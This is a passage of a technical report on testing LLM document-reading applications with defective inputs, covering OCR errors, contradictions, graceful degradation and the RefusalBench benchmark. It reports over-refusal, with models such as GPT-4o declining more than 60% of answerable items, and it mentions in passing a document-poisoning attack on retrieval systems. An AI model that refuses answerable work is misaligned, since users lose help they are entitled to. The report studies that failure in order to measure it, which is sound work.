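# Testing LLM applications with malformed, contradictory and incomplete documents

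## What are degraded inputs, and what do they test?

Many applications use large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer questions about documents such as invoices, contracts, medical letters and company policies. These documents are often imperfect. A scan may blur a digit, two versions of a policy may give different deadlines, or the page with the needed figure may be missing. Testing with degraded inputs means deliberately giving the application such documents and observing what it does. Roughly, a good response answers as far as the documents allow and tells the user about the problem. The failure testers look for is an *unsupported answer*, which states as fact something the supplied documents do not establish.

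A *degraded input* is a document, set of documents or request with a defect that affects whether the application can answer the question, or how certain the answer can be. The *defect* is the specific fault, such as a blurred digit. A coffee stain over an empty margin doesn't count because it doesn't affect the answer.

### From file to answer

An LLM application that reads documents is a chain of programs that includes the language model. File intake accepts an upload or fetches a file, and text extraction turns the file into characters. Scans and photographs require optical character recognition (OCR), which reads letters from an image. A document parser also tries to rebuild the tables and the reading order. If the material is too long to give the model in full, the application splits it into passages, stores them, and searches for the ones that best match each question. This design is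 called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A template then joins the passages, the question and the developer's instructions into a prompt. The model writes a response, and the output stage displays it or passes it to another program.

A bill of lading, the carrier's receipt for a cargo, shows how an error passes down this chain. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), which compares 58 models that read page images, includes a bill that gives its total, USD 426,370.00, in both figures and words. The OCR model GLM-OCR transcribed the figures as 420,370.00 but got the words right. If a RAG application stores that transcript and a user asks for the total, retrieval finds the right line because the text around the wrong digit is intact. The amount and the document both look normal, so the model will probably answer 420,370.00. The amount in words would expose the error, but only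 if it is in the same passage and the model compares the two. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *ParseBench-2*, a benchmark from the parsing vendor LlamaIndex, for financial tables, where one changed number becomes a wrong fact in the generated answer.

The page in this example was a clean computer rendering, without blur or creases, so the chain can create a defect that the file never had. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measured a related problem. It took 500 questions with known answers in the source text and checked whether the evidence was still recoverable after the text was cut into passages and filtered. With the smallest passages, 23 questions had become unanswerable before retrieval began, whatever search method or model was used.

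*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) sorts RAG errors by the stage that caused them and notes that errors in early stages tend to cause errors in later ones. Its taxonomy leaves out faults in the documents. This report includes them because the user gets the same wrong answer whether the fault is in the document or the system.

### Four families of defect

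The defects fall into four families:

- Missing information: a user asks who runs the company, and the supplied report never names the chief executive.
- Contradiction: one page puts annual revenue at $10 million and another puts it at $12 million.
- Ambiguity: a user asks for the amount on "the March invoice", and the folder holds two invoices from March.
- Damage: the file or its text is faulty, as when extraction turns revenue growth of +11% into 112%.

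The examples of the chief executive and the two revenue figures come from *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), which sorts defects into six categories. Three are missing information, contradiction and ambiguity. The others are false premises (such as a question about a "Mars division" that the company doesn't have), mismatches in the level of detail, and requests for opinions that facts cannot settle. A false premise fits under contradiction, since the request conflicts with the document. A question about a whole city's average income, when the text gives only two salaries, is a case of missing information. *RefusalBench* starts from readable text and has no separate category for damage.

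The families overlap, and damaged inputs are the ones that most often fall into more than one. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) describes a contract in which someone had struck out "ninety (90)" and written "sixty (60)" days instead. OCR kept every character but dropped the strikethrough, which left "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The downstream model attributed the wording to drafting errors in the contract. The contract was clear, but the extraction error made the text look contradictory. A test author therefore has to record both where the defect arose and what text the model received.

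Whether information is missing also depends on where one looks. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) reports a manual annotation of 800 unanswerable questions in six languages. Some had answers on the web that the retrieval step had failed to fetch, while others were too vague to answer or rested on a false premise. The request itself can also be incomplete. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner with a prescription of 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram who asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. Searching documents won't supply the weight, so the application has to ask the owner for it.

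### Two meanings of "adversarial"

People often call such test items adversarial, a word with two meanings. Testers use it for an item that somebody chose or wrote because it was likely to expose a failure. In computer security, it describes an input made by an attacker, such as a passage planted in a document store to make the application give a false answer or obey hidden instructions.

This report uses "degraded inputs" only in the testers' sense, to mean documents with ordinary defects or copies of those defects. *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) lists typing mistakes, conflicting versions, OCR noise and outdated pages that nobody removed, all of which accumulate "long before any adversary intervenes". It contrasts these with an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time using passages optimised for the purpose. That success rate describes a deliberately produced worst case and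 gives little idea of how an application copes with a badly kept archive. The paper does use attack vocabulary for one of the four ordinary corruptions it tests, "relevance poisoning", which consists of harmless filler on a related topic.

### Why clean accuracy cannot reveal the failure

A model may check whether a passage establishes an answer, or it may pick out whatever looks most like one. Both methods usually find the correct answer when the text contains it, so they get the same score on clean documents. Their results differ only when the answer is missing, doubtful or wrong.

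Models can score far lower with degraded documents than with clean ones. Yang and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects, together with short reference articles. A small model with 8 billion parameters got 42.3% right with no documents and 98.6% with clean articles. With articles that contained factual errors, it got 27%, which is worse than with no documents, and a test using only clean articles would not have shown this.

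The 27% does not necessarily show bad judgement. The corrupted articles presented a plausible wrong answer in the same authoritative tone as the original, and most RAG developers want a model to rely on its documents. The model could have rejected the wrong answer only by using what it had learned in training, and it would have learned nothing relevant to a private contract. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy on clean documents does not predict accuracy on degraded ones, but weaker evidence about whether models detect defects that are visible in the text.

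Picking the most accurate model doesn't solve the problem either. Kirichenko and colleagues compared accuracy with *abstention* (declining to give a definite answer) in models from 2024 and early 2025. The more accurate models abstained more reliably on maths problems with the key facts removed, but less reliably on questions whose answers had changed since the models' training.

Testing only a clean document and a badly damaged version may also miss the worst case. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted spaces inside words, a common OCR fault, and asked models to find which lines differed between two versions of a document. Inserting the spaces is a *perturbation*, a controlled edit that turns a clean item into a degraded one. They varied its *severity*, or strength, in eleven steps from clean text to text with a space between every pair of letters. Three model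 families (Gemini 3.0 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku) did worst at intermediate severities and partly recovered at the highest. This pattern depended on the task, as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku stayed near their best scores at every severity on single maths problems.

Scores for the extraction stage can also miss important errors. The usual measures average character differences over a page, so one wrong digit on a long page barely changes the score, as Doulcet and colleagues point out. Sun and colleagues measured the effect on final answers, using documents that carry meaning in their formatting, such as strikethrough or colour. OCR accuracy averaged 82.9%, but the accuracy of the final answers averaged about 53%.

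### What the clean counterpart is for

Every degraded item therefore needs a *clean counterpart*, the same item without the defect. Its most obvious use is to show whether the defect caused a failure, since a model that gets a degraded item wrong may simply have found the question too hard. For one of their test sets, Muhamed and colleagues addressed this by choosing 100 base questions that every leading model in their study had answered correctly before any perturbation.

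Clean items also catch the opposite fault, *over-refusal*, in which the application declines an item it could have answered. An application that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a set of unanswerable questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, came close to this in tests by Muhamed and colleagues. It answered only 4.3% of the items it should have declined, but it also declined more than 60% of those it should have answered. Those answerable items were mildly perturbed in a way that a competent reader would see through, which is why a test set needs low-severity items as well as clean controls.

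With pairs in hand, the basic measure is a subtraction. For a defect of type $t$ and severity $s$, Yang and colleagues define the impact on a model as

$$\Delta(t,s) = \text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}(t,s),$$

the accuracy with clean documents minus the accuracy with degraded ones. For the small model above that is 98.6 − 27, or about 72 percentage points. Pairs also allow a count of individual answers that flip. Across their models, the corruptions that assert something false overturned between 25% and 72% of the answers that had been right with clean documents.

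Comparing a clean and a degraded copy of a single page shows little about how degradation affects a model. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* tests models on 1,475 pages, each in three versions: a clean rendering, a digitally degraded copy and a physical or screen recapture, such as a phone photograph. The 112% in the list of defects comes from this set. Gemini 3.1 Pro misread the figure on a digital copy with simulated uneven lighting but read it correctly on both the clean page and the recaptured one, although recaptured pages are usually harder. The pattern is steadier across all pages and models, where scores fell by an average of 3.3 points out of 100 on the digital copies and 11.6 on the recaptured ones.

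The bill of lading's wrong total came from the clean version. A clean file can still produce faulty text, so testers who want a true control for the model have to inspect the text it receives.

### Fuzzing and SQuAD 2.0

Feeding software bad input on purpose, known as *fuzzing*, is much older than language models. The name comes from a class project at the University of Wisconsin in the autumn of 1988. The assignment, which Miller (2008) reprints in *Foreword for Fuzz Testing Book*, asked students to write a program that generated random characters and to use it to break as many UNIX utilities as possible. The idea came from a thunderstorm, when rain disrupted a dial-up phone line and the stray characters kept crashing ordinary programs. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) tested 88 utilities across seven versions of UNIX and crashed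 or hung between a quarter and a third of the programs on each version with full results. Their generator could record its output and reuse a random seed, so a tester could repeat any crash.

They counted a program as faulty only if it crashed or hung, and did not check whether its output was correct. That standard still suits testing file intake, where a corrupt PDF can crash a parser. It is almost useless for testing the model, which usually returns a fluent paragraph whatever it receives.

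The other ancestor supplied a standard for the answer itself. SQuAD was a popular reading-comprehension test in which a system had to find the answer to each question in a paragraph, and the answer was always there. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 unanswerable questions to make SQuAD 2.0. Earlier datasets had contained some unanswerable questions, but *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) attributes most of them to noise. Paid online workers wrote the new ones deliberately, fitting each question to the paragraph's topic and making sure the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 whaling treaty. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, but names the Bald Eagle Protection Act in the same sentence.

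The best system scored 85.8 on the original test but only 66.3 on the new one, where humans scored 89.5. The score, F1, measures word overlap with the reference answer, and on an unanswerable question only abstaining earns credit. A program that always abstained would have scored 48.9. About half of all wrong answers to unanswerable questions were the plausible ones that the workers had marked. Questions made unanswerable by automatic methods were much easier, with top scores at least 15 points higher. Rajpurkar and colleagues also inspected 100 of the questions labeled unanswerable and found that 7% had an answer, an early sign that such labels need checking.

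Scores rose fairly quickly, and by 2019 one system had reached 83. But SQuAD 2.0 tests a narrow case, in which a sound paragraph is paired with a question it does not answer. Later test sets cover more cases. Muhamed and colleagues trace this development through AmbigQA (2020), which tests ambiguous questions, FalseQA (2023), which tests false premises, and GaRAGe (2025), from which they built their own multi-document tests. They added 176 kinds of edit at three levels of severity and asked models to name the reason for declining to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues gathered 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, with over 35,000 unanswerable questions in total. Yang and colleagues put the defects in a store of 182,546 documents instead of in the question.

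All of these start from machine-readable text. The parsing benchmarks start from the page image, but most of them end with the transcript and include no questions about it. Sun and colleagues, however, took 570 documents from industrial use and followed each one from the page image to the final answer.

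## What counts as graceful degradation?

*Graceful degradation* is an older engineering term for what happens when a system can no longer do its whole job but keeps doing a specified part of it. On SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, a system could score only by abstaining, but an application that reads documents has more options. For example, if the total on an invoice is missing but the line amounts are legible, the application can add them up.

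### The idea in fault-tolerant computing

IEEE (1990), the engineers' association, defined fault tolerance in its software glossary as the ability to continue normal operation despite faults. Graceful degradation concerns what happens when normal operation is no longer possible. A draft by ISO/IEC JTC1/SC22/WG23 (2016), a standards working group, uses the term as another name for failing soft, in which a system reacts to a fault by continuing to work at reduced performance. The other reaction it describes is failing hard, in which the affected service halts.

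*Graceful Degradation Via Versions* (Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2007) argues that a degraded system should keep giving meaningful results, not merely keep running. The paper deals with storage spread over many servers, where failures can make the newest copy of a file unavailable. If one update changed two files together and only one of the new copies survives, returning the newest surviving copy of each file pairs a new file with an old one, a combination that never existed. Zhou and colleagues rule this out by allowing only combinations that reflect a consistent partial history of the updates. A document application can make the same mistake if it takes the deadline from last year's version of a policy and the fee from this year's.

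They also measure how much the fallback loses. If there were $n$ updates and the fallback reflects $k$ of them, the degradation degree is $n - k$, and lower is better. In one of their examples, an archive of source code has lost the March version of its Perl package. A strict rule would return the whole archive to its February state, which would undo an April update to the unrelated Python package. A more graceful rule would return only Perl to its January version and keep the April update to Python. Similarly, an LLM application that reads an invoice with an unclear due date should still report the total.

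*Specifying graceful degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991) proposes a general way to specify how a system should degrade. The designer lists constraints that normally hold. While the program can satisfy all of them, it must meet its preferred specification. When its environment forces it to satisfy a weaker set, the specification also permits behaviour that is "undesired but tolerated". This helps with testing because the designer decides in advance what is tolerable, so a tester can tell a degraded system from a broken one.

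The drawback is how much the designer has to write. *Robust Self-Configuring Embedded Systems*, a set of slides about software in machines, notes that the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of constraints and that the designer has to specify a response for each case. For example, an invoice might have four conditions: the total is legible, the line amounts are legible, the total matches the line amounts, and the due date has only one reading. These four conditions give up to $2^4 = 16$ combinations.

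A related term, robustness, is the degree to which a system works correctly when its inputs are invalid or its environment is stressful. Ladkin (2020), in *Robustness of software*, traces this definition to the same IEEE glossary, and a 2017 standard kept it. Ladkin argues that because robustness is a matter of degree, people should ask how robust a system is, not whether it is robust. He was writing after an English court case about Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. Courts had convicted some of the people who ran local post offices of fraud, in cases where the prosecution contended that Horizon's records were correct. The Post Office's barrister called the system "robust", meaning that it worked well in the overwhelming majority of cases and had controls to limit the damage in the rest. The judge found that Horizon could show transactions that had never taken place. A supplier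 who calls a document reader robust should also have to say which defects it handles correctly, and how often.

Ladkin also separates invalid input from mistaken input. In software that records living patients' temperatures, −30 °C is invalid, and a simple range check will reject it. But if a nurse measures 38 and types 36, the input is mistaken but valid, and a range check won't detect the error. Many degraded documents have this second kind of fault, like the bill of lading with the misread total. So the IEEE definition fits a corrupt file better than a wrong figure.

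### The ordered list of responses

For an LLM application, a response to a degraded input is graceful if it gives as much of the answer as the documents support, claims nothing beyond that, and tells the user what the defect is and which part of the answer it affects. Telling the user, or the next program in the chain, about the defect in this way is called *surfacing* it. Six responses can meet this definition. They run from the one that fulfils most of the request to the one that fulfils least:

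1. Resolve the defect and say how. Other evidence settles the matter, so the application gives the full answer with its reason.
2. Answer the supported part and name the gap.
3. Report both sides of a conflict, with the place where each value appears.
4. Ask a question, if the user is likely to know the answer.
5. Abstain with a reason.
6. Fail with a readable error. The file won't open, for example, and the application names the file and suggests uploading it again.

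The application should give the highest response on the list that the evidence justifies, so it should abstain only when nothing above abstention is justified. Applying the list separately to each part of a request lets the application give the total and ask about the date, for example, without anyone having to write a response for each of the 16 combinations.

Where "ask a question" ranks depends on the setting. In a chat, a short question takes the user a few seconds to answer and may be better than reporting two conflicting values. When an overnight job reads 10,000 invoices, nobody is available to answer, so the application has to flag the question for someone to review in the morning.

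Giving the right reason for abstaining is a separate skill from abstaining. In the single-document test by Muhamed and colleagues, GPT-4o declined nearly everything it should have, but it picked the right reason from a fixed set of codes only 54.1% of the time. The reason matters because a user who is told that information is missing will look for another page, when the actual problem may be that two pages disagree.

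### One invoice, four defects

The table shows how an application might respond to four defects in an invoice, introduced one at a time. The original invoice has lines of 400, 250 and 350 and a printed total of 1,000.

| Defect | Graceful response | Unsupported answer | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total is cut off | "The lines add up to 1,000. The printed total is cut off." | "The printed total is 1,000." | "I can't give a total because it is cut off." |
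| The total reads 1,100 | "The printed total is 1,100, but the lines add up to 1,000." | "You owe 1,100." | "This invoice contains an error, so I can't report any amounts." |
| The due date is 03/04/2026 | "The due date is either 3 April or 4 March. Do you know which date format this supplier uses?" | "Payment is due on 3 April." | "I can't process an invoice with an unclear date." |
| The second line amount is illegible | "I can't read the second amount. It would be 250 if the total is right and there are no other charges." | "The second amount is 260." | "I can't read every line, so I can't give the total." |

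When an invoice's total is cut off, the sum of the lines may not equal the amount due, because tax, delivery, a discount or a further line on a lost page would change it. The response should therefore call 1,000 the sum of the lines and mention that the total is missing. The right response also depends on the request. If a bookkeeper asks what total the supplier printed, the application should abstain from giving that figure, though it could offer the sum as help.

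If an invoice's items add up to 1,000 but its stated total is 1,100, the supplier may have added wrongly, left out a line for 100, or included a 10% tax without listing it. The user owes 1,000 in the first case and probably 1,100 in the other two. Nothing on the page makes one explanation more likely than the others, so the application should report both figures. If the invoice did have a line reading "tax, 10%: 100", there would be no conflict, and a warning would be a false alarm.

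The due date could be 3 April or 4 March unless something else on the page settles it. An issue date of 25/03/2026 would settle it by showing that the invoice puts the day first. An issue date of "4 March 2026" with payment terms of 30 days would also settle it, because the payment would be due on 3 April. The supplier's address is weaker evidence, because a British firm may use American invoicing software. If nothing settles the date, the application should give both readings and ask the user which is right. A payment program with nobody to ask could schedule the payment for 4 March, which meets either deadline, as long as it records the assumption where somebody can correct it.

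Whether the illegible line amount counts as a defect depends on the question. It makes no difference to a user who only wants the printed total. For a user who wants the line amount, the application can subtract the legible lines from the total to get 1,000 − 400 − 350 = 250. But then the lines can no longer be used to check the total, and the invoice has no other cross-check. If the total is wrong, the calculated line amount will be wrong too, and nothing on the invoice will reveal the error. If the amounts of 250 and 350 were both illegible, the application could say only that they add up to 600.

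Defects can also combine. If the second amount is illegible and the total is cut off, the application can't give either figure and can report only that the two legible lines add up to 750. With just one of these defects, it could still work out the missing figure. A test set with one defect per item would miss this case, so some items should have two.

Another bad response, which fits none of the table's columns, is to put the same warning under every output, such as "Please check all figures, as documents may contain errors." The warning is true and may look like caution, but it doesn't tell the user which figure to check. If it also appears on the clean counterpart of the invoice, it carries no information about the defect.

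### When to resolve a conflict and when to report it

People disagree about how many conflicts between documents an application should resolve itself. Those who want it to resolve them argue that users came for an answer and that many conflicts are easy. If two versions of a travel policy give different limits and the later one states that it replaces the earlier, an application that presents both limits as equally possible introduces a doubt that isn't in the documents. Someone who gets twenty such reports a day will also stop reading them.

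The case for reporting conflicts in the documents is that the rules for resolving them are less reliable than they seem. Choosing the newest document fails if it is an unapproved draft, and choosing the most common value fails if three pages copied the same mistake. If the application applies such a rule silently, the user doesn't find out that the documents conflicted.

For Muhamed and colleagues, whether a model should answer or refuse depends on whether the text itself resolves the contradiction. In their tests, a competent model should resolve a contradiction of the lowest severity and answer, but at medium and high severity it should refuse and name the contradiction. This seems the right place to start, but their protocol allowed only an answer or a refusal code. It had no separate category for the response in the middle of the list, "The printed total is 1,100, but the lines add up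 to 1,000", which is what most users would want.

The text often makes one value likely without settling the matter, and then the cost of a mistake has to enter. Let $p$ be the probability that the application's choice is right, $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong choice, and $c$ the cost of having a person check. Resolving the conflict without a check is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,L < c.$$

On the invoice with a total of 1,100, overpaying would lose 100. If a clerk's check costs 5, the application should choose a figure itself only if that figure is more than 95% likely to be right. For a search tool that summarises old newsletters, the loss from a wrong choice, $L$, is close to zero, so the application can resolve almost any conflict itself. Showing the user how it resolved a conflict lowers the expected loss, since the user may catch a wrong choice before acting on it.

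The weak point in this calculation is $p$. Muhamed and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to it. When they changed their prompts to ask for confidence, more than 73% of the predictions came with the maximum, while accuracy was between 40% and 69%. They tested models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may be better calibrated. Still, it is safer to take $p$ from a rule that people have checked against past cases, such as "a signed amendment overrides the original contract", and to write that rule into the application's instructions. If neither the documents nor such a rule settles the conflict, the application should report it.

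### Premises that the user supplies

Sometimes the user adds a fact that the documents lack. Suppose a user asks about the clean invoice, which lists no delivery charge, "Given that delivery costs 50, what do I owe?" An answer of 1,050 could be unsupported, or it could be ordinary cooperation with a user who knows about the delivery.

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) found that models questioned such premises less often when the premise gave them a number to calculate with. However, the paper notes that its main experiment never told the models to reject premises introduced in the question. It also notes, following the philosopher David Lewis, that in ordinary conversation it is cooperative to go along with what the other person has stipulated. On this reading, the answer is conditional, meaning that the user owes 1,050 if delivery costs 50.

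That defence doesn't cover the responses that attributed the invented premise to the source passage, which is false even if one accepts the premise for the sake of argument. The defence also depends on who supplied the premise. A user may have agreed on a delivery charge by phone and is entitled to assume it, but a figure from a retrieval step or another program has no such justification. Madiraju identifies these as cases where the models' default matters. Finally, the defence works only for premises that the documents leave open. If the user writes "given that the printed total is 1,200" and the invoice shows a different total, the application should point that out before calculating anything.

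For most applications, the dispute is easily settled by having the answer state the condition: "With a delivery charge of 50 you would owe 1,050. The invoice itself lists no delivery charge." Some applications, such as those used in audits, must rely on the documents alone. Madiraju recommends stating that requirement in the prompt and scoring it directly. Without such an instruction, marking a bare "1,050" as a failure would be harsh, but an answer that claims the invoice lists delivery at 50 is wrong under any instruction.

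### What developers and the law ask for

The companies that train the models publish their own descriptions of good behaviour. OpenAI's is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) announced a new version organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

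An example in the new version comes close to "resolve the defect and say how". Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that a model helping someone compare job offers may rely on priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes these assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) says that when a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible meanings if it can and seek clarification as needed. An earlier revision, on 18 August, is relevant to the dispute about premises. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe it as clarifying how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises", a phrase that covers both the contradicted total of 1,200 and the unlisted delivery charge.

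The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec contained the rules "Express uncertainty" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists both as guidelines, which are weak defaults that the context of a conversation can implicitly override. A developer whose prompt demands a single number for every field may therefore switch off the behaviour without meaning to. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, its current models do not yet fully reflect the document, so testers still have to measure what the models do.

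Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), rejects both vague hedging and over-refusal. It asks Claude to be helpful, but not in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way". Its honesty standards, which Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, include being calibrated, which generally means expressing as much confidence as the evidence warrants.

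Anthropic mostly prefers to train good judgement rather than impose strict rules, because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. But it accepts that clear rules make the most sense when errors are severe enough that people need to predict and evaluate what the model will do. In an application that pays invoices, for example, the developer shouldn't rely on the model's general character to choose between conflicting amounts of 1,000 and 1,100. It would be better to write the expected response to each kind of defect into the instructions and test for it.

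Once the high-risk requirements of the European Union's AI Act take effect, Article 15 will legally require providers of high-risk systems to make them as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings. The article mentions technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to do this. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, so a program that reads payslips to decide on a personal loan would probably be covered, while one that only reads invoice totals normally would not. Two payslips that disagree seem to be an inconsistency in the system's surroundings, but the article doesn't rank responses, so the loan program's provider would still have to decide whether the program should resolve the difference, report it or ask the applicant.

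## How is a set of flawed documents generated and checked?

Documents that are already defective usually have no clean version to compare them with, and someone has to work out the right response to each one. Testers therefore often start with a sound document and add the defect themselves, so they know what changed and how the application should respond. *RefusalBench* describes this process in unusual detail. Muhamed and colleagues released it in October 2025, and a peer-reviewed version followed in March 2026. Its single-document test set contains 1,600 items built from questions paired with Wikipedia passages. Its multi-document set contains 1,506 items, each with ten web passages, some relevant and some not.

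### Editing a clean question

Each set started with 100 clean questions that leading models had already answered correctly. Because of this control, all the questions are easy, so the results don't show how defects affect questions that are hard even without them.

The edits follow 176 written instructions, about ten for each combination of defect category and severity. Human experts set the logical condition for each instruction, three language models supplied examples, and a human expert checked them all. To generate a test item, a model receives a clean question, its passage and the instructions for one combination. It picks one instruction, applies it and explains what it changed.

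One instruction is to make a name ambiguous, so that it could refer to either of two things. In Muhamed and colleagues' example, the clean question asks when the East India Company took control of India. The passage gives 1611 as the year the company gained a foothold there, and the reference answer is 1611. The edited question asks only about "the company", and a sentence added to the passage states that the Dutch East India Company set up posts in India in the same period. The model should now decline to answer because the question is ambiguous.

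This item has two weaknesses. Gaining a foothold in a country isn't the same as taking control of it, so a careful reader might decline to answer even the clean question. Also, 1611 is still the only date in the edited passage, so a reader could reasonably give that date, say which company it belongs to and mention the other company. Models can agree on an answer that the passage doesn't quite support, so a person has to check the clean items as well as the edited ones.

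About a third of the items have low severity, and the model is expected to answer them. The edit adds an uncertainty that a competent reader can resolve from the text, such as a question that mentions "banks" when the passage is plainly about finance. Unlike clean controls, these items can reveal a model that declines whenever a text looks odd. At medium severity the text no longer supports an answer, and at high severity the defect is glaring, often a logical paradox.

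Mild edits are harder to produce than severe ones because they must raise doubt without removing the answer. Of the single-document edits by DeepSeek-R1, the best generator, 91.0% passed verification at low severity and 96.5% at high severity.

### How four models check the items

Four models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro) write their own versions of each item. All four then check every version, including their own. When checking, each model is given the clean item, the edited item and the intended label. It checks whether the edit follows the instruction and has the right severity, and whether a careful system would decline for the intended reason. An edited item is kept only if all four models approve it.

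This filter also changes the mix of defects. Verifiers approved 97.2% of contradictions in the single-document set but only 72.5% of ambiguities. For missing information, approval fell from 92.8% with one document to 72.5% with several, probably because the other passages can still contain the answer. The final multi-document set has 186 severe false premises but only 14 ambiguities of medium severity. False premises make up more than a third of the set, so an average over the whole set depends heavily on how models handle them.

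After the filter, an expert in computational linguistics read 180 items from each set, ten for each combination of category and severity. The expert passed 93.1% of the single-document items and 88.3% of the multi-document ones, so about 7% and 12% were faulty even though all four models had approved them. Ambiguity items had the lowest pass rates in both sets, at 88.3% and 83.3%.

These rates measure one expert's approval, so they aren't comparable to agreement between human annotators. The peer-reviewed version nevertheless describes them as higher than the annotator agreement on two well-known language datasets, 85.5% and 89.0%, although 88.3% is below the second figure. The expert also saw the intended defect and severity before judging. Someone who had to choose the right response without that information would probably reject more items.

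Models check each other's items because a model may approve its own work too readily. On average, the four models approved 91.0% of their own items and 82.1% of the others' items. The paper's text gives these averages for the single-document set, but they match its chart for the multi-document set. In the chart, the single-document averages are about 97% and 94%.

The gap is weaker evidence of favouritism than it looks, because a lenient verifier that writes poor items will approve its own items far more often than other verifiers do, even if it judges all items the same way, whichever model wrote them. In the multi-document chart, Nova Pro approved at least 99% of the items from every model. Claude Sonnet 4, the strictest verifier, approved 38.0% of Nova Pro's items, 75.7% of its own and 80.5% of DeepSeek-R1's. Only DeepSeek-R1 approved its own items more often than it approved any other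 model's.

Muhamed and colleagues also measured agreement between verifiers with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two verifiers give the same verdict, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each approved items at random at its own approval rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

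The lowest kappa was 0.061, between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 on the single-document set. GPT-4o approved about 99.9% of these items and Claude Sonnet 4 about 86.5%, so they would agree on about 86.5% by chance alone. A kappa of 0.061 therefore means they gave the same verdict on about 87% of items. Kappa is low mainly because GPT-4o rejected almost nothing, though the paper takes such low values as a sign that models apply fundamentally different standards. A verifier that approves almost everything adds cost to a unanimous vote and very little else, so a small team would probably lose little by using only two strict verifiers.

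### Detecting a defect and naming it

Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Each model had to either answer the question or decline with a code giving the reason. *Refusal accuracy* is the share of medium- and high-severity items that a model declined with the right code. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest with one document, at 73.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with several, at 47.4%.

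These scores depend on both detecting a defect and naming it correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 89.1% of the single-document items that it should have declined, so more than half of its shortfall came from giving the wrong reason. With several documents, it declined only 53.0% and its refusal accuracy fell to 36.1%, with most of the shortfall coming from items that it answered when it should have declined.

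The table gives average percentages for the nine leading models on medium- and high-severity items. In the remaining cases, the model declined but gave another reason.

| Defect | One document: answered | One document: declined, right reason | Several documents: answered | Several documents: declined, right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 12 | 88 | 57 | 29 |
| Contradiction | 12 | 83 | 44 | 42 |
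| Ambiguity | 50 | 31 | 32 | 38 |
| False premise | 4 | 53 | 12 | 53 |
| Wrong level of detail | 6 | 8 | 53 | 3 |
| Request for an opinion | 10 | 50 | 33 | 26 |

Refusal accuracy is lowest for questions at the wrong level of detail, but with one document this is mostly because the models refused under a different label. They answered only 6% of these items and labelled 82% as missing information, which is a fair label for a case like the question about a city's average income. Ambiguity is a more serious problem, because with one document the models answered half of the ambiguous items as if there were nothing to clarify. A score that requires the exact code counts both results as the same kind of failure, so testers should score whether a model detects a problem separately from whether it names the problem correctly.

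Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, the models with the best scores, had also helped to build the test. They were the two strictest verifiers, so both had approved the expected response for every item that was kept. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the *judge model*, the language model that grades responses, for the single-document set. These roles may have raised their scores, and a test set built by other models would show by how much.

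On the single-document set, models that declined more of the answerable items tended to answer fewer of the items that call for a refusal (a correlation of −0.78 between the two rates). Muhamed and colleagues conclude that models are forced to choose between too much caution and too little, but a correlation across models can't establish that for any one model. Claude Sonnet 4 did better than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both measures. It declined 32.2% of the answerable items, against 42.3%, and answered 10.9% of the items that call for a refusal, against 11.6%.

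### Do fixed test sets go out of date?

A published test set can end up in the training data of later models. Even with a private set, a team that keeps adjusting its prompt to the same items will eventually fit the prompt to them. In both cases the score rises without the application getting better at handling new documents. Muhamed and colleagues therefore recommend generating new items for every round of testing, and they support this with a theorem.

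Let $g_t$ be the average score that a model would get over all the items that are relevant in round $t$. The tester wants to estimate $g_t$ with an error of at most $\epsilon$. The drift $\Delta_T$ is the largest gap, in any round up to $T$, between $g_t$ and the average score on the kind of items that the fixed set came from. For a fixed set of $n$ items, the theorem limits the probability of a larger error in any round:

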